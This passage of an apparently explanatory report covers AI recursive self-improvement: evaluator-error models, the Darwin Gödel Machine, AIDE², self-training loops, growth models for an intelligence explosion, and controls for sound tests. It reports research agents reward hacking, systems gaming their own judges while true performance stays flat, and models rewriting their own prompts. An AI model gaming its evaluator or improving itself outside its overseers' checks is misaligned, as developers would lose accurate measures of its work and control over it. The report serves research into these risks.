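Lo and Zhao also simulated a case in which the best behaviour changed from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 was already adapted, λ was 0.1, and a variant could close up to half of the distance. On average, reducing regret to 1% of its starting value took 145 generations with selection alone and 22 with learning. It took 6.2 generations with one variant per generation, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten.

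Most of the gain from search comes from the first variant, when the evaluator has nothing to choose between. This gain depends on the assumption that every variant is an improvement, which is optimistic for AI systems that modify themselves. If half the variants were harmful, a single variant might not help at all, and a good evaluator would matter much more.

The maximum step also limits how much a larger search can help. If one variant can close the whole distance, G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. If a variant can close at most a fraction ρ of the distance, G can't exceed −ln(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5 this limit is 0.69, and a single variant already gives 0.31.

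An agent whose search uses up resources should therefore stop well before it runs out of ideas. If each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of the learning step and λ is 0.1, the plan that uses the fewest resources tries nine variants per generation when one variant can close the whole distance, five when it can close half, and three when it can close a fifth. When one variant can close only 0.5%, the plan that uses the fewest resources doesn't search at all. In this model, the agent should search less on harder problems.

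If speed matters more than cost and the variants can run in parallel, more search always helps. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that roughly 10,000 agents working at once had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. When variants must run one after another, the number of variants that minimises cost also gives the fastest progress per hour.

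### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Suppose the best behaviour is 0.8 but the evaluator treats 0.9 as best, so learning moves behaviour toward 0.9. In the table, behaviour starts at 0.5 and again moves half the remaining distance to its target each generation, without any search.

| Generation | Behaviour | Regret measured against 0.9 | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0.193 |
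| 1 | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.003 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.888 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Long run | 0.900 | 0 | 0.044 |

The lineage reaches the best behaviour in the second generation and then moves away from it. Measured results improve throughout, so the developer has no reason to stop. Lo and Zhao prove that measured regret falls exactly as fast when the target is wrong as when it is right. More search only gets the lineage to the wrong target sooner.

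Selection on real outcomes can slowly correct the mistake, as long as some lineage still has the right behaviour. A perfect lineage that starts at one in a million would need about 310 generations to become as common as rivals that have settled at 0.9. If the evaluator's target were 0.82, it would need about 10,500 generations, because a smaller error gives the perfect lineage a smaller advantage. The loss in each generation would also be smaller, but it would last much longer.

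### Comparing the two models

| | Harris | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Possible changes | Any change, for better or worse | Steps toward the evaluator's target |
| Best design | The best that the lineage can reach, which may have no limit | One fixed behaviour |
| How the lineage keeps gains | Only through preservation or locking | Learned behaviour never slips back |
| Evaluator | Part of fitness | Separate from real outcomes, and possibly wrong |
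| Result | Where the population ends up | How many generations it takes |

The models are hard to combine because Harris accounts for the loss of gains but not for speed, while Lo and Zhao get their speeds partly by assuming that nothing learned is ever lost. Even a small loss in retraining would change their result. If each generation halved its distance from the best behaviour but retraining then added 0.02 to that distance, the lineage would settle 0.04 away from the best behaviour.

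Generations also vary in length. Seventy-two rounds of editing a scaffold might take a few days, but 72 rounds of training large models, at several months per model, would take decades. In Lo and Zhao's model, λ, ρ and the number of variants stay constant across generations. This means better systems in the model don't become better at improving themselves, so it can't show whether a lineage would speed up.

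### Checking a real lineage

A laboratory can come close to meeting Harris's locking condition by saving every version. But a locked copy keeps running and competing for computation, whereas a saved file helps only if somebody notices that a gain has been lost and goes back to that file.

Comparing each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline, because tests are noisy. Suppose two versions each answer a separate sample of 1,000 questions and get about 70% right. If the new version is really one percentage point worse, it will still score higher almost a third of the time. Ten such mistakes would lower accuracy by ten percentage points without any single comparison showing a large drop. An occasional test against a version from many rounds earlier would catch the decline. Some versions that didn't score best are also worth saving, since their descendants may turn out better.

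The laboratory has to try restoring an old version to find out whether it can. The weights may be useless without the original scaffold, prompts and tools. In a good drill, the laboratory would restore the version on current equipment, repeat its old tests and have it produce a successor. If the lineage has been revising its own tests, the laboratory needs to have saved the old tests too.

The evaluator also needs to be independent of the lineage, and a different AI model may not be. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned small student models on each set of answers, then used the three large models to judge the students against one another. In most pairings, judges favoured the students trained on their own answers. For GPT-4o paired with Gemini, a judge's win rate for its own student was on average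 24% to 28% above the mean of the two judges' rates for that student. The figure would be 24% if, for example, each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%.

For GPT-4o paired with Llama, the difference was close to zero. That could mean neither judge was biased, or that both had the same bias. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence that either is independent. The bias was greater when the judge was more closely related to the source of the training data, and when more of the data was synthetic. It mainly affected subjective questions. A better check is to use results that no related model has judged, such as whether a repaired program runs correctly for its users.

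Preventing the lineage from accessing the test also helps. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the research agent AIDE² keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for the agent to tailor its changes to the test, but a hidden test can still reward the wrong thing.

Independent evaluation is expensive, and people who don't pay for it can still benefit from it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats it as a public good in a model where people and AI systems evolve together. When everyone shares the benefits equally, selection favours people who don't pay, and the checking that kept the AI systems aligned with human interests may die out. A laboratory that relies on other companies' evaluations has the same incentive not to pay, so it matters who pays for the tests and whether they have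 a reason to continue.

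## What agents that rewrite themselves or train models have achieved

In Lo and Zhao's model, better systems never become better at improving themselves. Several research teams have built systems that could, because the version that wins one round helps to make the next. Most of these systems change only the scaffold, which affects how well an agent uses its model. A few also change the model's weights, which can give the model new abilities.

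### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible for almost any realistic change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The initial coding agent was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps.

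1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The program tests the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

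After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of that difference is probably luck, since the 38% was the highest score among many agents. A two-week run cost about $22,000, according to the news site The Decoder.

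Many of the accepted features were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, or attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations, repeating the experiment with one part removed each time. In the first, the original agent did all the editing, so agents still inherited improved code but the editor never got better. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The second had no archive, so every round started from the latest version that could still edit code, and a bad edit made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than either ablation on both benchmarks.

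These comparisons test accumulation more directly than a rising score does. The best score so far can never fall, so it would rise even across 80 unrelated attempts. Each ablation keeps the repeated rounds but removes one way for later gains to depend on earlier ones, though neither removes inheritance entirely. Scores would have been just as good without the archive if keeping old versions contributed nothing, and just as good with the original editor if the improved agents were no better at improving agents.

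The archive mattered partly because progress wasn't steady. In the line leading to the best agent on SWE-bench, the agents produced at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but later descendants beat every earlier agent. Similarly, the evolution of the logic function EQU in Avida sometimes depended on a harmful mutation.

The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%.

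Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an announcement by one of the organisations that built the system, treats better coding scores as proof that the system has become better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption. It is plausible, since editing an agent is a coding task, but the agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

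### AIDE² and the problem of lucky improvements

The company Weco AI applied the idea to agents that do machine-learning research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues describe AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of tasks on a fixed budget, guided by scores it can see. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better than the current best agent's on hidden data.

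In the main run, however, a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years proposed every rewrite, so the agents being improved didn't rewrite themselves. The research agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it edited used Gemini 3 Flash. The run therefore resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation with a fixed editor, although this editor was much stronger.

Over eight days, the editor proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The engineers' own agent scored 0.749 on the same scale. In two repeat runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

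A simple calculation shows how little the number of acceptances proves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, imagine a loop in which no proposal is any better than the starting system and scores differ only by chance. The second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

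1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2

Three such runs would average 12.6 acceptances, and AIDE² had 13. Luck alone would also raise the grade. The highest of 100 random scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if chance typically moved each grade by 0.03, the grade would rise by 0.075.

The timing in the main run is harder to explain this way. Useless proposals would set most of their records early, with only about 1.5 expected after step 20, but AIDE² accepted five proposals after that step. The calculation also assumes independent errors, so Chen and colleagues offer it as a reference point, not a model of real loops.

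The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that weren't used to choose the agents. On all four, the final agent matched or beat the one Weco's engineers had built. One involved a physics-based weather model, unlike anything in the selection tasks. But the gains weren't steady, as the agent from step 47 beat the final agent on two of the four.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They had agents speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the speed-up remained when the code ran inside a real training program. The original agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent, although nobody had selected for less reward hacking. The final agent also found a scoring script that failed all of a task's test cases if any one crashed,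 and repaired the script instead of exploiting it.

To test whether improved agents are better at improving other agents, the researchers started six new 50-step runs from the agent produced at step 47. That agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the engineers' agent did it in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs using the step-47 agent neared their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for those using the engineers' agent, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that automated editing can produce a better research agent, but it doesn't establish whether that agent is also better at editing agents.

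### Training the next model

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights and had the trained model help train the next one. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. In each cycle, the model wrote a plan dividing a task among several copies of itself, the copies carried it out, and the model compared the result with the best so far and suggested changes.

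Once this search had found a good plan for a task, the system ran the plan 18 times and had the model rank the results. It then fine-tuned the model on the records of up to 15 of the best runs for each task, with the plan removed, so that the new model would learn to divide up work without being told how. The new model took over all three jobs in the next cycle.

The loop ran for two cycles. On three tasks kept out of the fine-tuning, outside judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) preferred the first new model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of comparisons, excluding ties, and the second new model's work to the original's in 69.9%. The second new model also beat the first in 60.8% of comparisons. Results on public benchmarks were mixed.

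| Benchmark | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (data-driven science) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data science) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

Scores on DSBench and Terminal-Bench changed by no more than the usual variation between trials. The score on MLR-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research, rose more clearly, from 1.58 to 2.40.

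Training made the model more likely to delegate part of the work successfully. In 110 runs without a plan, the original model did so once, the first new model in 48 runs, and the second in 87. Training also made the model a better judge, although the training examples included only task work. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after the first cycle and to 93% after the second.

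Lee and colleagues also have some evidence that the first new model was better at making improvements than the original. When the original model carried out both its own plans and the new model's, the new model's plans led to better work in 64% of comparisons. The same model carried out both sets of plans, so the difference must come from the planning. However, eight of the 12 tasks in this comparison had supplied the training data, and the advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. It also isn't known whether the second cycle's gain depended on the first cycle. One way to find out would be to use both cycles' computing budget on data from the original model and compare the results.

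Other work on weights covers only part of the loop. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues trained a language model to write its own fine-tuning data. The model rewrites a passage as training text, a copy learns from that text, and the model is rewarded if the copy answers questions better. The model trained in one round writes the text in the next, so skill at writing training data can build up. The copies are used only to score the text, so what they learn from the passages isn't passed on.

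Evolved populations of models pass on weights, but an outside program usually handles the reproduction. GENOME, for example, applies evolutionary operations to LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons used in some fine-tuning. It appears in the paper on introspection by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Models in such a population can improve over many generations without any of them learning to train a model.

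PostTrainBench separately tests whether an agent can train a model. The agent gets ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small base model. The trained model is then scored, but it never trains another model. Success would therefore show that an agent can do one step of the process, but would provide no evidence about inheritance between steps.

| System | What changes | Who produces the next version |
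|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | The parent agent |
| AIDE², main run | Scaffold | A fixed agent built by engineers |
| Lee and colleagues' loop | Weights | The newly trained model, within a fixed procedure |
| Self-written fine-tuning data | Weights | The newly trained model, within a fixed procedure |
| GENOME | Weights of adapters | An outside evolutionary program |
| PostTrainBench | Weights of a separate model | Nobody |

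### Where improvement stops

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and separates bounded improvement, which aims at a fixed outside standard, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the improvement process. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. Gains tend to be largest where the evaluator is most reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable evaluators, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least reliable.

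Some of the gains are also narrower than they look. In one study covered by the survey, nine language models revised their own literary translations. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while accuracy improved less and inconsistently. The revisions also moved the text toward the model's usual style. The survey uses the term "scientific amnesia" for another problem, in which an automated researcher can get better results from one project to the next without accumulating any knowledge of methods. The survey has little evidence on the most advanced systems because AI laboratories publish only part of their work.

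Progress can plateau for several reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the system has run out of useful changes to try, so new versions keep scoring worse than their parent even on a test that leaves plenty of room for improvement. The original AIDE² agent had this problem in its own searches because it always built on its best solution, so nearly all its attempts on one task came from a single draft. The evolved agent keeps five strategies going and regularly tries a different one on its best solution. If progress resumes when changes come from another branch or a stronger editor, the earlier supply of changes was the problem. Lee and colleagues found that a stronger model in the planning role reached successful plans much sooner, while a stronger evaluator alone helped less.

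The test may also have stopped detecting improvement. This is obvious when scores approach 100%, but a small test can miss improvements at much lower scores. With 60 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so a real improvement of three points could easily go unnoticed. A larger or harder test would distinguish the versions again.

When a system games its evaluator, its measured score keeps rising while its real performance stays flat, so a developer who looks only at the internal score won't see the plateau. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a system whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers, although a hidden check showed no increase in how many were correct. They also cite a robot whose new skills repeatedly passed their tests without the robot ever completing the task.

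When the underlying model is the limit, different scaffolds level off at similar scores, and a better model raises them. A developer checking for this should try the new model in the latest scaffold as well as the first, because testing only in the first can miss the improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original scaffold but did better in the evolved one.

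### When models choose to stop

A loop can also end when the model declares it finished. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), Stroganov kept the weights of six language models fixed and gave the models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it, or declare that no further change was worthwhile.

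One kind of instruction told the model to create a better version of itself, another told it to make itself happier, and the third set no goal. Each model had three runs under each kind of instruction, for 54 runs in all, and most were limited to 20 rounds.

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. When Stroganov extended another of those runs to 101 rounds, GPT-4o kept adding material, such as procedures for calming a crisis. Grok-4 tended to stop when it had no goal or was pursuing happiness, but not when it was trying to improve.

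These decisions are poor evidence about whether improvement was still possible, because each model chose its own standard and judged its own work. A model may have stopped after two rounds when more would have helped, or continued for 100 while adding useless text. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained common themes in the prompts, but the models replaced earlier wording instead of adding to it. What the models wrote about their values may differ from how they behave.

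### Controls for a sound test

Few studies have the controls needed to establish that self-improvement accumulates. Of the 114 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22% reported tests of at least two complete runs. An AI assistant did most of the classifying, and in a sample classified by people the figures were 45% and 14%. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four compared an earlier improver with a later one, giving both the same starting point and budget.

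To test whether improvements accumulate, researchers can compare a self-improving system with a control that uses the same amount of computation but modifies only the original agent. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the control would be 80 separate modifications of the original agent, with the same tests and the same choice of model. If the best of these matches the best agent from the real run, building on earlier gains added nothing. The computation budget should include failed proposals and evaluation, because otherwise the self-improving system could do better just by searching more.

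Held-out tasks protect against lucky selection, as long as nobody uses them to choose the final version, but not against a bias that the final judge shares with the judge used during selection. Suppose the selection judge scores long answers too highly, and this raises the evolved system's score by 10 points more than the original's. If the final judge has the same bias at 80% strength, the final test will overstate the improvement by 8 points, even on new tasks. Having experts grade a sample would help expose this bias.

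Each repeat has to run the whole loop again, because testing one final agent many times only measures that agent more precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two methods as large as the typical spread between runs, researchers need about 16 runs of each. At $22,000 per run, that costs roughly $700,000.

Testing whether an improver has got better requires giving the old and new versions the same starting system and budget. Otherwise, the system being improved changes along with the improver, and the effects of the two can't be separated. For example, if any improver could add 10 points to system A and 80 to system B, an early improver working on A would look one-eighth as effective as a later one working on B, even though the two were equally good. The six extra AIDE² runs used the same starting system and budget for both versions. Testing whether improvement continues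 beyond one generation would require the winning improver to produce a successor that is tested the same way, and repeating this for several generations with the original improver included each time.

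## Judging whether improvement could run away

Gains can build on one another for a very long time without coming any faster. A clear example is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* bacteria grown from one ancestor. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of every population into fresh broth, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the sugar runs out. They also keep frozen samples, so they can revive the ancestor and have its descendants compete against it. They measure fitness as the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's when the two compete.

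In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted a curve to the first 50,000 generations. Average fitness after t generations is roughly

(1 + 0.005t)^0.095

which gives 1.45 at 10,000 generations and 1.7 at 50,000. The curve has no ceiling, and it fitted the data better than a curve that had one. But it keeps getting flatter. If it held indefinitely, fitness would take about 300,000 generations to double and more than 400 million to double again.

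In that experiment, being fitter doesn't make a bacterium much better at producing useful mutations. AI research could be different, because a better AI system may be able to do more of the research that produces the next one.

### A growth equation for AI research

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work AI systems can do on a fixed amount of hardware. Let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that can be written as

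proportional growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

Here c is the baseline productivity of research, a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and b measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. The bacterial curve has the same form, with R constant and b about 10.5.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories add staff and equipment. If AI systems did all of it, software that was twice as good would provide twice as much research effort on the same hardware. R would then be proportional to S, and the growth rate would be proportional to S^(a − b). What happens next depends on the ratio r = a/b:

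- if r is below 1, each doubling of S takes longer than the last;
- if r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential;
- if r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner, which is runaway improvement.

Each doubling takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes a time T. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, so ten doublings (a 1,024-fold rise) take about 5.8T. In theory, infinitely many would fit into 7.7T. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and ten take about 30T. If T were three months, ten doublings would take about a year and a half with r = 1.2 and about seven and a half years with r = 0.7.

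In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the tipping point with AI systems that write papers. One system writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If the next doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if this pattern continues, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Each doubling needs more papers than the last in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of systems grows faster than the number of papers needed.

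Fast progress doesn't show which case applies, because raising c makes every doubling quicker but leaves r unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. In that model, progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly speeds up.

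### What limits do to the curve

No real process can reach infinity, but we can infer little from this about how far or how fast improvement could go first. Suppose r is 1.2, the first doubling takes four months, and no doubling can take less than one month because each new model has to be trained. After ten doublings, which take about 23 months in total, the doubling time reaches one month and stays there. Growth is then only exponential, but software still improves about 4,000-fold every year.

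Training might not set a fixed minimum time between generations of AI. Eth and Davidson point out that if efficiency rose 30-fold, a laboratory could use part of the gain to train three times faster and the rest to train a larger model. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, all the later runs together would take another six months. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress would accelerate less. Davidson estimated elsewhere that retraining could make the rise from automated research to strongly superhuman AI take up to about three times as long.

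Fixed hardware delays software improvement and also puts a ceiling on it, because only finitely many programs can run on the hardware. As software approaches the ceiling, r must fall toward zero. A ceiling 1,000 times above the starting point would still leave room for about ten doublings.

Eth and Davidson doubt that the ceiling lies just above the first systems able to automate research. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers in 2025 were using nearly 10^26 to train the largest models. If people can learn with a hundredth of the computation, training could presumably become far more efficient. The comparison is rough because estimates of the brain's computation are uncertain and a newborn brain already contains the results of evolution. Still, nothing suggests that human researchers are close to the ceiling.

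### Estimates of r

Researchers can in principle estimate r before AI does the research. If software has been improving at a steady rate, a times the growth rate of R must equal b times the growth rate of S. So r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If these rates are 14% and 10% a year, r is about 1.4.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch.

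| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. It is based on improvements in training efficiency between 2012 and 2022, with research effort measured by the number of authors on relevant papers. Author counts don't capture changes in researchers' skill or computing resources. The estimate in the last row, which is rougher still, divides a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

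Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Including better fine-tuning, better scaffolds and faster text generation might double r, because these multiply the benefits of better training. Including new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion at 30% to 60% if AI fully automates the research, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

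The adjustments are judgements, and they affect the estimate as much as the data do. The final range also covers very different outcomes, since with b = 1, ten doublings take about 2T at r = 2 and about 75T at r = 0.5. The estimate is a good reason to take runaway improvement seriously, but it can't show that r is above 1.

### Objections to the feedback loop

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same, new ideas might have to wait to be tested. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. It also reports that an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

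Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more experiments as software improves. AI researchers could also remove bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation.

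That reply is weaker if the best methods work only at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that they do. In their extreme example, capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the quality of the algorithms, C is the computation used for training, and min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. If C is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more unless C also increases.

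In the equation, b already accounts for the objection that ideas get harder to find. But estimates of b based on history may be too low, because each increase in hardware let researchers look for easy improvements at a new scale. They would not have that opportunity if hardware stayed fixed.

Early successes by AI agents may also come from easy improvements that people hadn't bothered to make. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot picks quickly at first, but once the low apples are gone, adding more copies of it helps little.

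One test of this uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or $2,500, though it describes the human cost as very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%. AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest so far.

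Finally, some tasks may continue to need people. Eth and Davidson note that if AI did 95% of the work, the same human staff could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. But this gain would happen only once. If the human tasks were all essential, research effort would level off at 20 times what it was before, and progress would then slow as further advances became harder.

The same problem can arise inside the software. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, training has two necessary steps and AI can improve only one. If the steps start out equally costly, making one free only halves the total cost. This produces a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at the step AI can't improve.

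### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. At present, research effort grows less than proportionally as software improves. If R is proportional to S^m, the growth rate is proportional to S^(am − b), so progress accelerates only if m × r exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues in effect estimate this product. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that progress speeds up even if staff and computing power stay the same.

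One estimate of r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which are researchers and chips. Efficiency, the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1.

The estimate of m uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For m to be 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

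They estimate the actual figure at 9% by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave no speed-up and that recent models make Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, based on a survey of those engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, doubling efficiency adds only about 48% to research effort, so m and the product are both about 0.56.

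The conclusion that present feedback isn't self-sustaining depends heavily on the inputs, so the table gives the product under other assumptions. The tenfold growth in efficiency is another published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and it covers more than the early stage of training. The twofold productivity gain is at the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers.

| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
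|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely to be an overestimate. Gains on engineers' tasks also overstate gains in total research effort, which includes experiments. Both considerations support their conclusion. But 9% per point is an average over 16 points, and the recent rate may be higher. If productivity doubled over the last four points, the rate would be 17% or more per point, which is above their threshold.

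They suggest another way to estimate m. Older research implies that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If so, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. Laboratories don't publish that share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

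Money can also create a feedback loop, since better models bring in more revenue, which can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calculation because they expect it to be slower than the software loop. It could make improvement accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to do so.

In a July 2026 note on the work for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that the calibration was loose and meant as a first draft. They found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

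### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper about what would happen if the feedback did become strong enough. They include Alan Chan, the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

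The paper's central argument is that automation could greatly enlarge the workforce that develops AI. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, says that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Those systems would help to build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that this could compress years of progress into months or less. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028, AI will be completing research projects that take months.

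Adding a million researchers is a different effect from having each gain speed up the next. Suppose automation multiplied research effort by 1,000 and a were 0.5, because extra researchers get in one another's way and compete for chips. Progress would immediately become about 32 times faster. If r were 0.7, progress would then slow down, but years of progress at the old rate could still fit into months. At least for a while, society would have much the same trouble keeping up as it would in a runaway.

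The paper doesn't present an explosion as certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists the obstacles the paper acknowledges: limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and lengthy training runs. Much the same uncertainties make r hard to estimate, so the paper does more to strengthen the case for preparing than to narrow the range of forecasts.

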